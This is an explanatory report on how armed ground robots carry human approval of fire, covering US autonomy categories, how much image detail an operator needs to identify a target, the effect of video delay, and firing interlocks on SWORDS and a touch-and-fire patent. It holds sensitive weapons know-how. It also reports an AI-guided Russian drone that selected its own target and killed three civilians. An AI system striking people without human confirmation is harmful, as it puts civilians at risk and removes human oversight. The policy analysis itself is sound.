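# Human visual confirmation before armed ground robots fire, and when it might be relaxed

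## What is an armed ground robot, and who fires its weapon?

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon, most often a machine gun. A soldier drives it and aims its gun from a distance, using a screen and hand controls, although on many models software now does part of the driving and aiming. These robots appeal to armies because nobody is inside if the enemy destroys one. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* quotes a Ukrainian nickname for the machines, "avatars".

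Many ground robots carry no weapon. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov's count of more than 7,000 ground-robot missions by Ukrainian forces in a single month. Much of that work is hauling supplies, and one colonel says robots handle 70% of his brigade's frontline logistics. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also lists casualty evacuation, combat engineering, and laying and clearing mines. Armed robots raise the further question of who chose the target and whether that person saw it.

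### The machine and its crew

One fairly simple armed robot, which Ukrainian units have begun testing in combat, has four wheels with airless tyres, a protected hull and a turret armed with Kalashnikov rifles. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Frontline units test new robotic turrets armed with assault rifles* gives low cost and quick scaling as the reasons for using such a common rifle. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) lists a heavier weapon, the large-calibre machine gun, as the most common armament on Ukrainian robots.

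The vehicle carries a remote weapon station, a motorised gun mount with cameras, which the operator aims and fires from somewhere else. Armies already used these on crewed vehicles so that the gunner could stay under armour. The US Army's M153 CROWS is a standard example. According to the Army's *Equipment Piece of the Week Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station CROWS* (2012), the mount holds any of four weapons, from a light machine gun to an automatic grenade launcher, and keeps the weapon steady while the vehicle moves. Its sensors are a daytime video camera, a thermal camera that shows heat, and a laser rangefinder. By 2012 it could already do a fair amount of what is now called robotic gunnery, including scanning a chosen sector by itself, following a target automatically, aiming ahead of a moving target, and blocking fire into no-fire zones.

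A robot's operator can find targets using cameras that are not on the robot. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), citing a Defense One report, describes a Ukrainian robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, that defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones overhead spotted enemy movement and relayed targeting data to the robot's remote operator.

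A radio or satellite link carries pictures from the robot to the operator and commands back. Its range varies widely. A representative of the company that makes the Ark 1, a Ukrainian robot, told Janes that the robot works up to 500 metres from its controller where satellite navigation is unavailable, and that the company could drive it from Kyiv over Starlink, the satellite internet service. When jamming or terrain breaks the link, which is known as link loss, the operator can neither see the target nor stop the gun.

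The control station may be a handheld controller or a vehicle full of screens. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest public account of who does what in such a vehicle. It describes a week of trials at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018, when one crew of soldiers and one of marines operated an armed robot Humvee from a second Humvee. Running one robot took five people: one drove the control vehicle, one commanded, one worked a long-range scouting sensor, one drove the robot and one was its gunner.

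In that crew, the commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger. For safety, only the gunner could turn the gun, but the commander could call up the picture from both the gunner's sight and the scouting sensor. Mobility Engineering Technology's *CROWS Second Screen Boosts Situational Awareness For Vehicle Crews* gives a good practical reason for sharing the picture. The unit it reports on wired a second screen to its weapon stations so that senior crew members could use their judgment to help a gunner with perhaps a year or two of experience.

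The U.S. Army planned to have each crew operate more robots. Its *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys* describes control vehicles carrying a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the back, who run two armed robots between them. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reports that the Army later cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme and asked industry for a commercial vehicle instead. In smaller set-ups, one operator may do the work of driver, gunner and spotter.

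### One engagement in six steps

US Army crews learn a five-step drill for direct fire: detect, identify, decide, engage, and assess. For a robot, it helps to treat searching and tracking as separate steps, because software does most of its work there. The sequence up to the shot then has six steps: search, detect, track, identify, decide, and fire.

Suppose a robot with a machine gun sits at the edge of a wood, covering a farm track. During the *search*, its cameras sweep slowly across the sector, which the mount can do unaided. When something warm moves behind a hedge, a person may notice it on the screen, or software may *detect* and mark it. If the software also suggests what the object is, engineers call the function aided target recognition. In the Wingman trial, the fire-control software could pick out possible targets within the gun's field of view. The soldier operating the scouting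 sensor could also find a possible target, measure its distance with a laser and put a symbol on the commander's map.

Next the gunner selects the object and the software *tracks* it, keeping the gun aimed at it and correcting for the bullet's flight. In the simulator, the Wingman crews also had "slew-to-cue", which automatically swings the gun to a point another sensor has reported. They liked it and asked for it on the real vehicle, where the engineers had left it off because elevation errors made the aim inaccurate.

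At this point the loaded gun is tracking something that nobody has yet confirmed is an enemy. To *identify* it is to work out whether it is, for example, an enemy soldier, a farmer or somebody from the operator's own side. The military standard is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object in the sights is a lawful military target. On Wingman, the commander and gunner identified objects by looking at the video feeds. Marking an object as friendly or hostile was slow because the commander had to go through several menus, and the crews asked for a quicker method.

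*Deciding* whether to fire is a separate step, because a lawful target may have bystanders next to it, or the unit may have orders to hold its fire. Once the order is given, the gunner arms the weapon and *fires*. Somebody then has to look again to see what the burst did.

All of this can happen very quickly. Evaluators at Fort Benning exposed their targets for 50 seconds, and one comment from the crews' debriefing was that most firefights end within ten seconds.

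Software routinely searches for, detects and tracks targets, and can suggest what they are. Armies normally require a person to make the final identification, decide whether to fire and release the weapon. Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that makes the Protector weapon station, described nearly the same division in 2019, after firing a Javelin anti-tank missile from an Estonian robot called THeMIS. "All engagements are strictly human in the loop," it told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, adding that every other operation could have some form of assistance. Visual confirmation, or "eyes on target", is the operator's check of the target on live sensor imagery before approving fire, and is among the steps that Kongsberg left to people.

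### In the loop, on the loop

Discussions of armed robots often rely on the phrase "human in the loop," which has a more exact counterpart in American policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to popular phrases such as "human in the loop."

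| US category | Who selects the target | Operator's part | Popular phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Chooses an individual target or a specific group | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Watches, and can stop the engagement | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | None needed after activation | Human out of the loop |

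Formally, an operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person intervene. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role and very little on how advanced the technology is. A crude gun that shot at anything warm would therefore be autonomous, while a robot with the latest image recognition would be semi-autonomous if a soldier chose each target.

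Under the directive, an operator can choose a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of target, such as one model of tank wherever it appears. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one based on the original choice. The same question would arise for a ground robot ordered to engage "the squad in that treeline" as soon as the squad moved.

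The semi-autonomous category also covers more than "human in the loop" suggests. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify targets, rank those already selected, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The category includes some missiles that lock on only after launch, whose crews rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. No one has to be looking at the target when such a missile finds it. Requiring visual confirmation is stricter, so an army could drop that requirement for some shots and still truthfully call the weapon semi-autonomous.

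Officials use the phrase loosely too. In a statement printed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, the Pentagon maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), however, a person can exercise the "human judgment" that the directive requires by assessing the area and deciding to send in a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive's text better supports the Research Service's reading, since it defines weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out a route for approving them.

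These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best available guide.

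### Driving is not firing

News reports often call a robot "autonomous" without saying which part of it they mean. The Wingman Humvee, for example, had separate systems for moving and shooting. C4ISRNET reported in 2018 that one software package drove the vehicle, either under remote control or by itself from one map point to the next. A second system watched for targets and tracked them, and a remote weapon station held the gun. A person still had to press the trigger. During the 2018 live-fire runs, the team chocked the robot's wheels whenever the gun was loaded, because an Army safety memo restricted live fire on the move.

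The reverse is also possible. A soldier could steer a robot to a crossroads by joystick, park it, and switch on an autonomous firing mode, in which the robot selects a target and shoots without anyone approving that target. A reporter who considered only how the robot is driven could fairly call it remote-controlled.

The gun may be easier to automate than the driving. RAND stresses how much computing a robot needs to cross a battlefield. An army can put the computers on the robot, which makes it more expensive and complex, or keep them elsewhere and depend on the vulnerable control link. A parked gun avoids most of this problem. The journalist Kelsey Atherton, writing for C4ISRNET in 2019, judged the technical barrier to autonomous targeting and firing "present but minimal". That is probably right about aiming at a moving shape and shooting, but it is much less convincing about identifying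 the shape, which is the purpose of visual confirmation.

### What the weapon can do and what its users allow

If the barrier is low, the person at the trigger is there largely because somebody decided to keep a person there. Just Security makes this argument using the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission that the drone could otherwise complete alone. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each target. Users reportedly operated the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it could have run as an autonomous one.

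Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether an operator controlled a weapon or it acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Video of an explosion wouldn't settle the dispute, because the drone could cause the same explosion with or without an operator's control.

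Capability and permission also change in different ways. Giving a gun the ability to pick out and follow a person takes engineers, data and testing. Permission can depend on a software setting, a unit's operating procedure or a minister's policy, any of which someone with the right authority can change quickly. The two are still related. Just Security notes that restrictions often exist because the technology still fails in ways that worry the people accountable for it, from hacking to attacks on the wrong target. Such restrictions might well loosen as the machines improve, or as a war makes the failures seem more tolerable.

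To understand human control of an armed ground robot, we need to know what the operator sees, for how long, and what the controls require before the gun will fire, not just that there is a human in the loop. We also need to know what would lead an army to drop the human check on a weapon that can already shoot without it.

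## What does the operator have to see before firing?

Before firing, the operator has to work out from a picture on a screen whether something is there, what it is, and whether it is lawful to shoot it. These judgments need very different amounts of detail. A few pixels can show that something warm has moved behind a hedge. Telling a rifle from a shovel takes many more, and even a perfect picture may not show whether the man with the rifle is trying to surrender.

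Since the 1950s, engineers have measured how much detail observers need to tell what they are looking at. Their results give a rough idea of how close an armed robot must be to a target before its operator can confirm what it is.

### Detection, recognition and identification

Designers of military sights divide the task of seeing a target into three levels. *Detection* means noticing something of possible military interest. *Recognition* means telling its class, such as a tank or a truck. *Identification* means telling which member of that class it is, such as a T-72. This engineering sense of identification is narrower than the military standard of positive identification, because an operator could correctly name the model of a pickup truck and still have no reason to think it is a lawful target.

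In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army night-vision scientist, quantified these levels. His observers looked through image intensifiers, which brighten a dim scene, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of black and white bars. Johnson expressed the difficulty of each task as the number of line pairs (one black bar and one white bar) that would fit across the vehicle when the bars were just wide enough for the observer to tell apart. A line pair takes up at least two pixels on a digital camera.

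For a 50% chance of success, Johnson's observers needed 1.0 ± 0.25 line pairs for detection, 4.0 ± 0.8 for recognition and 6.4 ± 1.5 for identification (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, 2015).

Success half the time is a poor standard for opening fire. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published a formula for other probabilities, which later researchers refined. In the version below, *N* is the number of line pairs the observer can make out across the target, and *N*₅₀ is the number that gives a 50% chance:

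$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1+(N/N_{50})^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

An operator needs about 11 line pairs for a 90% chance of identifying a target, which is 1.75 times the number needed for a 50% chance. With half the number needed for a 50% chance, the probability drops to about 11%. The formula assumes unlimited time, which an operator in a firefight doesn't have.

Later models kept Johnson's levels but changed the measurements. The US Army's ACQUIRE model of 1990 measured targets in two dimensions instead of one, and set the figures at 0.75 for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. In *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) objected to Johnson's method because it counts only the finest detail an observer can make out and ignores how clearly a camera shows coarser detail. The method also predicts poorly for digital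 cameras and software-sharpened images.

Their replacement adds up, across all sizes of detail, how far the target's contrast exceeds the least contrast the observer could see. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004), in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, found that one Johnson line pair corresponds to about 2.7 units on the new scale for recognition and identification. Johnson intended his figures only for rough estimates, and they are still good enough for that.

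Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also argue that identification is always a comparison. The range at which a sensor can identify a T-72 depends on which other vehicles it might be confused with. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s. Egypt, on the American side, owned American M60s as well as Soviet T-62s, which look like T-72s. Observers could tell friend from foe at longer range if the Egyptians brought M60s. Likewise, it is easier to tell a soldier from a man in a white shirt than from a hunter in camouflage.

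People still make mistakes with good pictures. Even at close range, trained observers in the Army's experiments averaged only about 90% correct, and the researchers could not link the remaining mistakes to image quality, training or apparent motivation. They didn't know whether soldiers in the field make the same proportion of errors.

### An example: the Droid TW

One example with some public specifications is the Droid TW, the Ukrainian robot that held an intersection in 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* gives a detection range of up to 1.5 km by day and 1 km at night, and says the machine gun can engage people or vehicles up to 1 km away.

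Suppose exactly one line pair fits across a person at 1.5 km and the zoom stays fixed. Halving the distance doubles the number of line pairs, so at 375 m the operator would have the four needed for recognition, and at about 235 m the 6.4 needed for identification. At 1 km, where the gun can still hit, there would be only 1.5 line pairs. Johnson's figures and the formula above then give a 5% chance of recognition and a less than 2% chance of identification.

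When the target is a person, the operator often needs to see something smaller than the body, such as a held object. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) filmed a person holding each of 13 objects in front of his chest, including rifles, an axe and a shovel, and showed the thermal images to 17 observers. The observers needed 2.5 line pairs across a width of only 0.24 m to see that the person held something, 3.5 to tell whether it was a weapon, and 5 to name it. Adomeit calls these values preliminary because the person stood still, facing the camera, and the observers had unlimited time.

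The table combines both sets of figures. It is based on an overall size of 0.75 m for a person, a value US Army researchers use, and on the assumption that the ministry's detection ranges correspond to one line pair across that size.

| What the operator can make out | Line pairs needed | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is there | 1 across the person | 1,500 m | 1,000 m |
| Its class | 4 across the person | 375 m | 250 m |
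| Which member of the class | 6.4 across the person | 235 m | 155 m |
| A person is holding something | 2.5 across the object | 190 m | 130 m |
| The object is a weapon | 3.5 across the object | 135 m | 90 m |
| Which weapon it is | 5 across the object | 95 m | 65 m |

These are not measurements of the Droid TW. The ministry doesn't define "detection", and its figure might be for detecting a vehicle, which is easier to spot than a person, or for detection by software instead of a human observer. Camera sellers often use an undemanding definition. Infiniti Optics' *DRI Explained*, for instance, counts a target as detected when it covers at least two pixels, and adds that this is too few to confirm what the target is.

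The assumption behind the table is at least realistic for a modest thermal camera. Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues used one with 640 pixels across a 10-degree view in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*. At 1.5 km, two of its pixels span about 0.8 m, which is roughly the 0.75 m measure for one person.

If the published range refers to the widest view, a fourfold optical zoom would in principle extend recognition from 375 m to 1.5 km. Digital zoom wouldn't help in the same way, because it adds no detail. Despite these uncertainties, recognition takes about four times as much detail as detection, so a robot whose gun reaches two-thirds of its detection range can hit things that its operator can't recognise without zooming in.

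### Why the real view is often worse

Zooming in narrows the operator's view. In the example, recognising a weapon at 1 km would take about sevenfold zoom. A view that started 10 degrees wide would then cover a strip only 24 m across at that distance, and the gunner would not see anyone outside it. Operators therefore switch between wide and narrow views. In the Army search experiments that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, observers typically switched three times before finding a target, even with a good camera and plenty of targets.

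A robot's camera may also sit low, where tall grass, a ditch or a parked car can block it, and the operator may have no other view. In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, a Ukrainian who drives a supply robot says he gets only the front camera's picture: "We only see the road." Extra cameras help, but they give the operator more to watch. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that one American soldier found the pace of working with all-round cameras challenging, while another wanted a better view downward on slopes. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* adds that American bomb-disposal teams have long struggled to judge depth when they drive robots by video.

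Software then compresses the video to fit it through a radio link. This blurs fine detail, so researchers have modelled compression as a form of blur. Dim or weak images also contain noise, which appears as speckle. Sjaardema and colleagues cite experiments in which blur and noise together hurt observers' performance much more than either did alone. In a 2008 experiment, increasing the contrast didn't significantly improve recognition, possibly because the important features were already too blurred.

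Thermal cameras make people easier to find at night and in fog than ordinary cameras do, but they don't show colour or markings. In one test, observers needed 7.5 line pairs of resolution to tell twelve kinds of tank apart in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. An armband that distinguishes one army from another could be invisible to a thermal camera if it was as warm as the sleeve beneath it.

Camouflage and clutter also reduce the distance at which an operator can detect someone. For a moderately cluttered thermal scene, Sjaardema and colleagues give the number of line pairs needed for a 50% chance of detection as 6/ΔT² + 0.75, where ΔT is the target's thermal contrast with its background in degrees. The people whom Boettcher and colleagues filmed by day had a contrast of about 2.4 degrees, which gives 1.8 line pairs. If a heat-blocking cloak cut the contrast to one degree, the operator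 would need 6.75 line pairs, and would have to be almost four times closer just to have the same chance of noticing the person.

How soon an operator reacts may also depend on training. In a 1995 experiment, military observers tended to react to a possible target at once, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain. Reacting quickly is useful for spotting an ambush, but waiting for certainty is closer to what confirmation requires.

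### Delay

The operator's live video is always slightly delayed. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of remotely controlled robots, divides the delay into the time it takes for a command to cross the network, for software to process it, for the machinery to respond, and for the video to return. An armed robot has the same kinds of delay, but the machinery is a gun mount instead of robot arms.

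If the operator's video is half a second old, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second is already 0.75 m from where the operator sees him, which is more than the width of a body. *ExtremControl* (2026) puts typical human reaction time at about 200 milliseconds, so the person walks another 0.3 m before the operator reacts.

Delay hurts most when things change quickly. In the *ExtremControl* experiments, added delay cut the share of table-tennis balls that a remotely controlled humanoid robot returned from 80% to 20%, but only slowed cube stacking from 7.6 seconds to 10.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten people to steer a simulated wheeled robot. Their driving became significantly slower and less accurate as the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. None of these experiments involved aiming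 a gun, but they suggest that a half-second delay is a serious handicap in a task that depends on quick corrections.

Tracking software can solve much of the aiming problem, but not the problem of confirmation. Because it runs on the robot, it can keep the gun on a walking person while the operator watches delayed video. If the person drops his rifle or a child steps beside him, the operator sees it late, and an order to stop takes more time to reach the robot.

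Field conditions can make the link worse. *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* quotes developers who complain that Starlink terminals become unreliable when a robot shakes over rough ground, and reports that cloud, rain and tree cover weaken the signal. A frozen picture is especially dangerous because the operator can mistake it for a quiet scene. A visible timestamp on each frame would at least show the operator how old the image was.

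### A second view from above

Small drones can show the operator some of what a robot's low camera misses. RBC-Ukraine's *Робот із кулеметом і повітряна розвідка* (2026) describes an assault in which Ukraine's 225th Separate Assault Regiment used aerial reconnaissance to watch over advancing infantry while a robot with a heavy machine gun gave supporting fire. A drone can show the far side of a wall, the people near a target, and where those people came from. It can also show where friendly soldiers are, which matters greatly when they are advancing beside the robot's line of fire.

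The difficulty is matching the drone's video to the gunsight image. Suppose the video shows two armed men and a third person in a ditch, while the gunsight shows one warm shape above the edge. The operator must work out which of the three it is. A map symbol helps only if its position is accurate.

It also matters who is watching the drone's video. If the gunner has it on a second screen and can follow the same person from one picture to the other, the drone adds to visual confirmation. If the drone pilot reports by radio that there are two enemy soldiers in the treeline, only the pilot has seen them. The report may be good information, and artillery crews routinely fire at targets that someone else has observed, but the check then depends on the pilot's judgment and on the gun pointing at the people the pilot meant.

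### What a sharp picture can leave open

Better cameras can help an operator identify an object, but they help less in determining whether the law allows an attack on a particular person at that moment. The law protects civilians who are taking no part in the fighting and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Infiniti Optics' definition of identification includes telling a soldier from a civilian. This works if uniforms and weapons reliably distinguish the two. Identification in the test by Boettcher and colleagues depended on such cues. Actors played nine kinds of people, grouped as friendly forces, combatants and non-combatants. Every combatant carried an AK-47 rifle or a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, while the non-combatants carried objects such as a broom, a shovel, a stack of pipes or a television camera. An observer who could make out the object and the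 clothing could usually tell which group the person belonged to.

Even in the experiment, a weapon alone didn't identify an enemy, since one group of friendly soldiers also carried AK-47s and grenade launchers. The problem is harder in a real village, where a farmer may own a rifle and a fighter may have put his down. The experiment didn't include armed civilians or insurgents who wanted to surrender, so its results can't show how well observers would judge them.

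It can also be hard to tell whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A soldier lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and a thermal image might look much the same in each case. Raised hands are easier to interpret, but to signal surrender this way, a soldier has to know that the robot is there and that its camera is pointing at him. He may also be unable to safely drop his weapon or leave cover while others are shooting.

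More time and a different view can help with some of this. An operator who sees a man fire, throw away his rifle and start crawling could reasonably reach a different conclusion from one who sees only the last two seconds. Sound could also help. RBC-Ukraine has reported on Ukrainian ground robots that can relay voice messages and two-way speech, which would let an operator call on someone to surrender and hear the reply. Higher resolution can't replace such information, because the operator has to judge what a person has done and intends to do.

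### Live video, still images and software labels

An operator could approve a shot after watching live video, after looking at a still image, or after reading a label that software has put on a target. A person approves the shot in all three cases, but sees different amounts of the target.

The best direct comparison comes from Boettcher and colleagues. Most of their observers were serving military personnel who had scored at least 95% on a qualifying test. They watched videos, up to ten seconds long, of an actor walking around a small square, or looked at still images showing one side of the actor. The researchers blurred the images by different amounts to find how much detail the observers needed to choose correctly among the nine kinds of people half the time, after correcting for guesses.

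With a thermal camera, the figure on the newer Army scale was 16 for video and 63 for stills by day, and 24 for video and 56 for stills at night. Observers could study a still for as long as they liked but saw the video only once, so extra time didn't make up for the missing movement.

With the rough conversion of 2.7, the daytime results equal about 6 and 23 Johnson line pairs. In the Droid TW example, an operator who could make this choice from video at 250 m could make it from a still only within about 65 m. Movement may not account for the whole gap, because the video also showed the actor from all sides. Several stills from different angles might close part of the gap.

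A still image also lets the operator confirm only what was there when the camera took it. That may be a minor weakness if the target is a tank that has sat in the same yard all morning. But if the image is ten seconds old, a person on foot could since have walked 15 m, picked up a wounded friend or raised his hands.

A label removes the operator further from the target. The Droid TW already has software that labels targets. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted in Hubina's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot*, says extra equipment lets the robot detect, recognise and track targets autonomously, and describes the function as recognising "enemy personnel". Software might learn to pick out a helmet, a rifle or a way of moving, but those features may not be enough to show that a person is an enemy. An operator who sees only the word "enemy" can't check how the software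 reached that conclusion.

Some weapons may strike without an operator seeing the target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Under a requirement for live visual confirmation, a person would have had to check the software's choice before the strike, though that person might still have approved it.

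The term "eyes on target" fits live video if the delay is short and the video shows enough detail, for long enough, for the operator to judge what the person is doing. A still image can help identify a fixed object, but calling it "eyes on target" is misleading when the target can move. Approving a software-generated label without looking at the target doesn't qualify. The label might sometimes be more accurate than a tired soldier's glance at a blurred screen, but an army that relies on it should describe the process as approval of a software classification.

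Most systems will probably combine these methods by drawing a labelled box on live video. The operator can then inspect the person inside the box, but may look less carefully because of the label, a tendency known as automation bias. A practical test is to hide the label and ask whether the picture alone would justify the shot. In the Droid TW example, at 1 km without zoom, the picture would contain one and a half line pairs.

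## How is human approval built into the weapon's controls?

Once the operator has looked at the target and decided to shoot, the controls need to carry the firing signal to the gun reliably and keep the gun from firing when nobody has sent one. The best public example is SWORDS, a small American robot whose manufacturer described its safeguards in a patent. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and many accounts of what happened next are wrong.

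### The SWORDS firing chain

Foster-Miller of Waltham, Massachusetts, built SWORDS by putting an existing remote-controlled gun mount on Talon, its tracked bomb-disposal robot. The robot stood about a metre high and usually carried an M249 light machine gun. Officials stressed the human role from the start, and The Washington Times (2005) reported that a SWORDS fired only when its operator pressed a button after identifying a target on the robot's video.

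That button was the last of several controls. *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method* (Morin, Deguire and colleagues, 2011), the company's patent, describes the full sequence. The operator first turns a key switch, and the robot moves the gun's own safety catch to "off". The operator then lifts a cover and throws a second arming switch, which powers the firing circuit. A third switch, also under a cover, fires the gun. After each arming step, the robot sends back a signal and a light on the control unit confirms that the step took effect. If the operator does the steps out of order, the unit signals an error and the gun won't fire.

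A knock, a slip of the hand or a single electrical fault should therefore not be enough to fire the weapon. In automatic mode, though, one press of the last switch produces 2.2 seconds of fire. *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014) quotes Robert Testa, an Army engineer, who said such guns fire ten rounds a second. At that rate, one press would release about 22 rounds. A walking person would cover more than three metres in those 2.2 seconds.

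The patent also describes two ways for the operator to stop the robot. The main control unit has a stop switch, which puts the gun's safety catch back on. A second handheld unit has a kill switch, which cuts the robot's power so that it stops driving as well as shooting. This second unit has its own battery and a separate radio link with a longer range, so it should still work if the main controls fail or the robot drives out of their range.

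Both units send the robot a short message at regular intervals. If either message stops arriving, the robot reacts as though someone had pressed the switch on that unit. When the main link comes back, the gun stays safe until the operator arms it again.

Morin and colleagues note that the kill switch typically leaves the safety catch where it was when the power went off. The robot then can't fire electrically, but a soldier who approaches it may find a loaded machine gun with the catch off.

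None of these switches detects whether the operator has looked at the target. The video travels over a different radio from the commands, so the picture could freeze while the command link and the armed gun kept working normally. The circuit ensures that a person wanted the gun to fire, but whether that person was looking at the target depends on training and orders.

### What happened in Iraq

The Army announced in December 2004 that SWORDS would go to Iraq early the next year, according to the online magazine Strange Horizons, but the robots arrived more than two years late. Michael Zecca, who managed the programme, said in the summer of 2007 that three had been in Iraq since April and that the Army had formally approved them for combat in June. *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq* also quotes him as saying that they had done reconnaissance and street patrols, and that he knew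 of no case in which one had fired.

A year later, Foster-Miller vice president Robert Quinn told Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, that senior Army leaders had safety concerns and that the robots sat in fixed positions behind sandbags. If the robot couldn't move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? Lt. Col. Matt England, an infantry officer who worked on the Army's requirements for ground robots, also described them as used only for static defence in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action* in 2009. The robots were probably used mainly for guard duty from fixed positions. The patrols Zecca described may have taken place in the first weeks, or he may have had poor information from Iraq.

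In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that a SWORDS gun had started moving when nobody meant it to. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) turned this into a report that robots had swung their weapons towards American soldiers in Iraq and that the Army had retired them from combat. Fahey had also said that no gun had ever fired by itself.

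Corrections followed within days. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported Foster-Miller's statement that the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor failed and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company said it had fixed both wiring faults with double soldering and backup circuits. Fahey confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq.

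Foster-Miller had a product to defend, and its account doesn't fit everything that came out later. Almost a decade afterwards, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a robot's chassis had moved without a command at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment, whereas Foster-Miller had dated its three incidents to "a few years ago". Fahey spoke of the turret, not the chassis, and AFCEA listed "uncontrolled movements of its weapon" among the robot's limitations. All of these accounts come from officials, journalists or company staff, not from soldiers who operated a SWORDS in Iraq.

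According to the accounts, SWORDS robots moved without a command on a few occasions, apparently all in the United States. Nobody has produced evidence that one aimed at American soldiers in Iraq. The robots didn't fire in combat either. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) quotes the Army's deputy project manager as saying in 2008 that the division had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the gun in combat.

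The firing safeguards seem to have worked, but they applied only to the trigger. Separate motors drove the turret and tracks, and a loaded gun that turns by itself is alarming even if it cannot fire. Fahey said that "everybody lost confidence in it" and blamed a rushed development. England had opposed the deployment partly because of concerns about the robot's reliability and soldiers' lack of proper training. The Army had authorised 80 more robots but never funded them.

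### Three ways to build in approval

On SWORDS, the operator aims the gun with a joystick and fires it with a switch. Using the switch both approves the shot and fires it, and the gun does not fire otherwise. However, the operator has to do all the aiming, using a delayed picture and a gun designed for a soldier's shoulder. Charlie Dean of QinetiQ, which owned Foster-Miller, lists the difficulties in *Armaments and Munitions for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a set of slides from about 2013. One is that an infantry weapon has only a single safety. Armed robots need several independent safeguards to pass safety tests, so the designers have to add the rest.

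A "touch and fire" screen divides the work differently. Software finds and follows the target, the operator approves it, and the software then shoots. A US patent, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), describes one such design in detail. Three signals must all reach the gun before it can fire:

- an *activation* signal, which the operator sends to let the targeting software take over the weapon station;
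- an *arming* signal, which the operator sends to approve the engagement and to select the weapon, such as a gun or a missile;
- a *trigger* signal, which the software generates.

Once active, the software scans its sector, locks on to a possible target and requests the operator's approval. While it waits, it raises the confidence it requires to keep tracking the target, to reduce the risk that the operator approves one person and the gun shoots another. After approval, the software checks that it has held the same target throughout, that the approval came within a time limit and that the system has been stable. It then notifies the operator and fires.

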